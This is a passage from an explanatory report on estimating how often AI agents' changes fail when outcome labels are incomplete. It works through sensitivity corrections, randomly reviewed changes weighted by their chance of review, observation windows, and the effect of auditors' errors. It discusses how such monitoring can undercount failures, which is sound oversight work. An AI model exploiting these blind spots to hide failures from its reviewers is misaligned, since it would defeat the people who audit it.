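The correction can also mislead when sensitivity differs between agents. In an earlier example, agent A failed on 8% of its changes and agent B on 12%, but the labels caught 90% of A's failures and 40% of B's. If both agents made the same number of changes, the labels caught 60% of all failures. Applying that average to each agent gives

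- agent A: (0.0812 − 0.01) / (0.6 − 0.01) = 12.1%
- agent B: (0.0568 − 0.01) / (0.6 − 0.01) = 7.9%

These figures nearly reverse the true rates. With each agent's own sensitivity, the formula gives the correct 8% and 12%. A company therefore needs to audit each agent separately, and probably each type of work too, which splits the audited cases into smaller samples.

The same thing can happen to one agent over time. Suppose customers begin to check their invoices more carefully, and sensitivity rises from 0.4 to 0.5 while the agent still fails 10% of the time. The observed failure rate rises to 5.9%. Correcting it with the old sensitivity gives 12.6%, so the agent appears to have got worse.

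### Random review at a known rate

Random reviews can break the feedback loop in which a learned policy treats unreviewed changes as safe. If people also review the changes that look risky, the company has to record the probability with which it chose each change for review.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 configuration changes and the policy flags 200 as risky. Reviewers check all 200, plus a random one in ten of the other 800. They find 40 failures among the 200 flagged changes and 6 among the 80 chosen at random.

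Each failure in the random sample stands for ten, because each change had a one-in-ten chance of selection. The weighted estimate is 40 + (6 × 10) = 100 failures, or 10%. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Two simpler calculations give very different answers:

- Dividing the 46 failures by the 280 reviewed changes gives 16.4%, which is too high because reviewers saw mostly risky changes.
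- Dividing them by all 1,000 changes gives 4.6%, which is too low because it treats every unreviewed change as a success.

In the earlier example, review was worthwhile above a failure rate of 5%. A policy that learned from the 4.6% estimate would stop reviewing configuration changes, while one that learned from the weighted estimate of 10% would continue. The company can use the same weights when it trains the policy, counting each randomly reviewed change ten times.

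Large weights make the estimate noisy. With only 80 random reviews, the 95% range runs from about 5% to 15%. The method also needs every type of change to have some chance of review. If the company never reviews changes to a certain folder, weighting can't make up for the missing evidence. Reviewers also have to examine every change the draw selects, because if they skip the long ones, the recorded probability of review is wrong.

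Im chose 120 conversations for hand-labelling to cover different patterns of disagreement between the scoring methods, then gave each a weight of this kind so that together they represented all 2,160.

### Waiting for the window to close

Random review does not help with failures that only appear in use. For those, the company should leave a change unlabelled until its observation window closes. This would correct the scores in the earlier example, where two agents that both failed one time in ten got 91.7% and 95.1%. If the company counts only changes at least a month old, when every failure has its label, the agents have 50 failures in 500 changes and 31 in 310, so both score 90%.

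Early failures should also be left out of the score until the successes from the same period can be counted. Suppose an agent merges 100 changes a month, and its failures take a week to appear. After two months, the older 100 changes have produced 90 successes and 10 failures. The newer 100 have no success labels yet, but about 8 have already failed. Adding those 8 to the score gives 90 successes out of 108, or 83%, which is too low. The company should still repair the 8 failures immediately.

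The right window length depends on how quickly failures appear. Thirty days can be too short, as it was for the Linux kernel's reverts, but a longer window delays the score further.

### What each remedy costs and still misses

| Remedy | Main cost | Delay | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rule | Very low | Until successes drop sharply | Occasional failures and tasks with no visible outcome |
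| Relations between calls and results | Collecting records of clean runs | Almost none | Wrong values that fit every known relation |
| Check on writes | Specifying when a write is due | Almost none | Writes with the wrong content |
| Model that reviews patches | Model calls and wrongly rejected work | Short | Defects that its evidence does not expose |
| Random audit of labelled successes | Skilled people's time | The window plus the audit | Rare failures and the auditor's mistakes |
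| Rogan–Gladen correction | Little after the first audit | No extra delay | Changes in *s* or *f* since the audit |
| Random review with weighting | Reviewing changes that look safe | A short wait before the merge | Whatever reviewers cannot see before use |
| Waiting for the window to close | Little | The whole window | Later failures and those nobody notices |

A company with little time would probably gain most from a small random audit, because it shows whether the other remedies are needed. If the audit finds hidden failures, their type suggests which detector to build. For example, a comparison with the ledger can reveal missing foreign customers, and a check on writes can reveal undue refunds.

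An auditor's mistakes can distort the estimate of hidden failures. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of the hidden failures but also wrongly fails 5% of the sound changes. In the sample of 200, the auditor would flag about 10 real failures and 9 sound changes. The company would estimate that 9.7% of its labelled successes are hidden failures, when the true figure is 6.3%.

Errors of this size are plausible. The two people who labelled Im's conversations agreed in 84% of cases on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, and in 75% on whether it had made the right decision about writing to the database. They agreed in 65% on whether it had complied with the policy, and in 74% after they met to clarify the criteria. When two people disagree on a quarter of cases, at least one of them must be wrong on at least an eighth of all cases, which is twice the rate of hidden failures in the example.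 Im's sample included many disputed conversations, so ordinary changes may be easier to judge.

Showing auditors the existing label can make their judgements less independent. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this makes people more likely to agree with it. The company can hide the labels and mix some labelled failures into the sample, so that auditors do not assume every change was a success.

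A second auditor helps to expose unclear criteria, but agreement between auditors is weak evidence that they catch failures. As Jarmak points out, two graders who pass everything agree perfectly. The company can learn more by planting known failures among the changes and counting how many the auditors find. If they find 8 of 10, their sensitivity is around 80%, though with only ten cases the margin of error is wide. Real hidden failures may also be harder to spot than planted ones, since everyone who worked with the code has already missed them.
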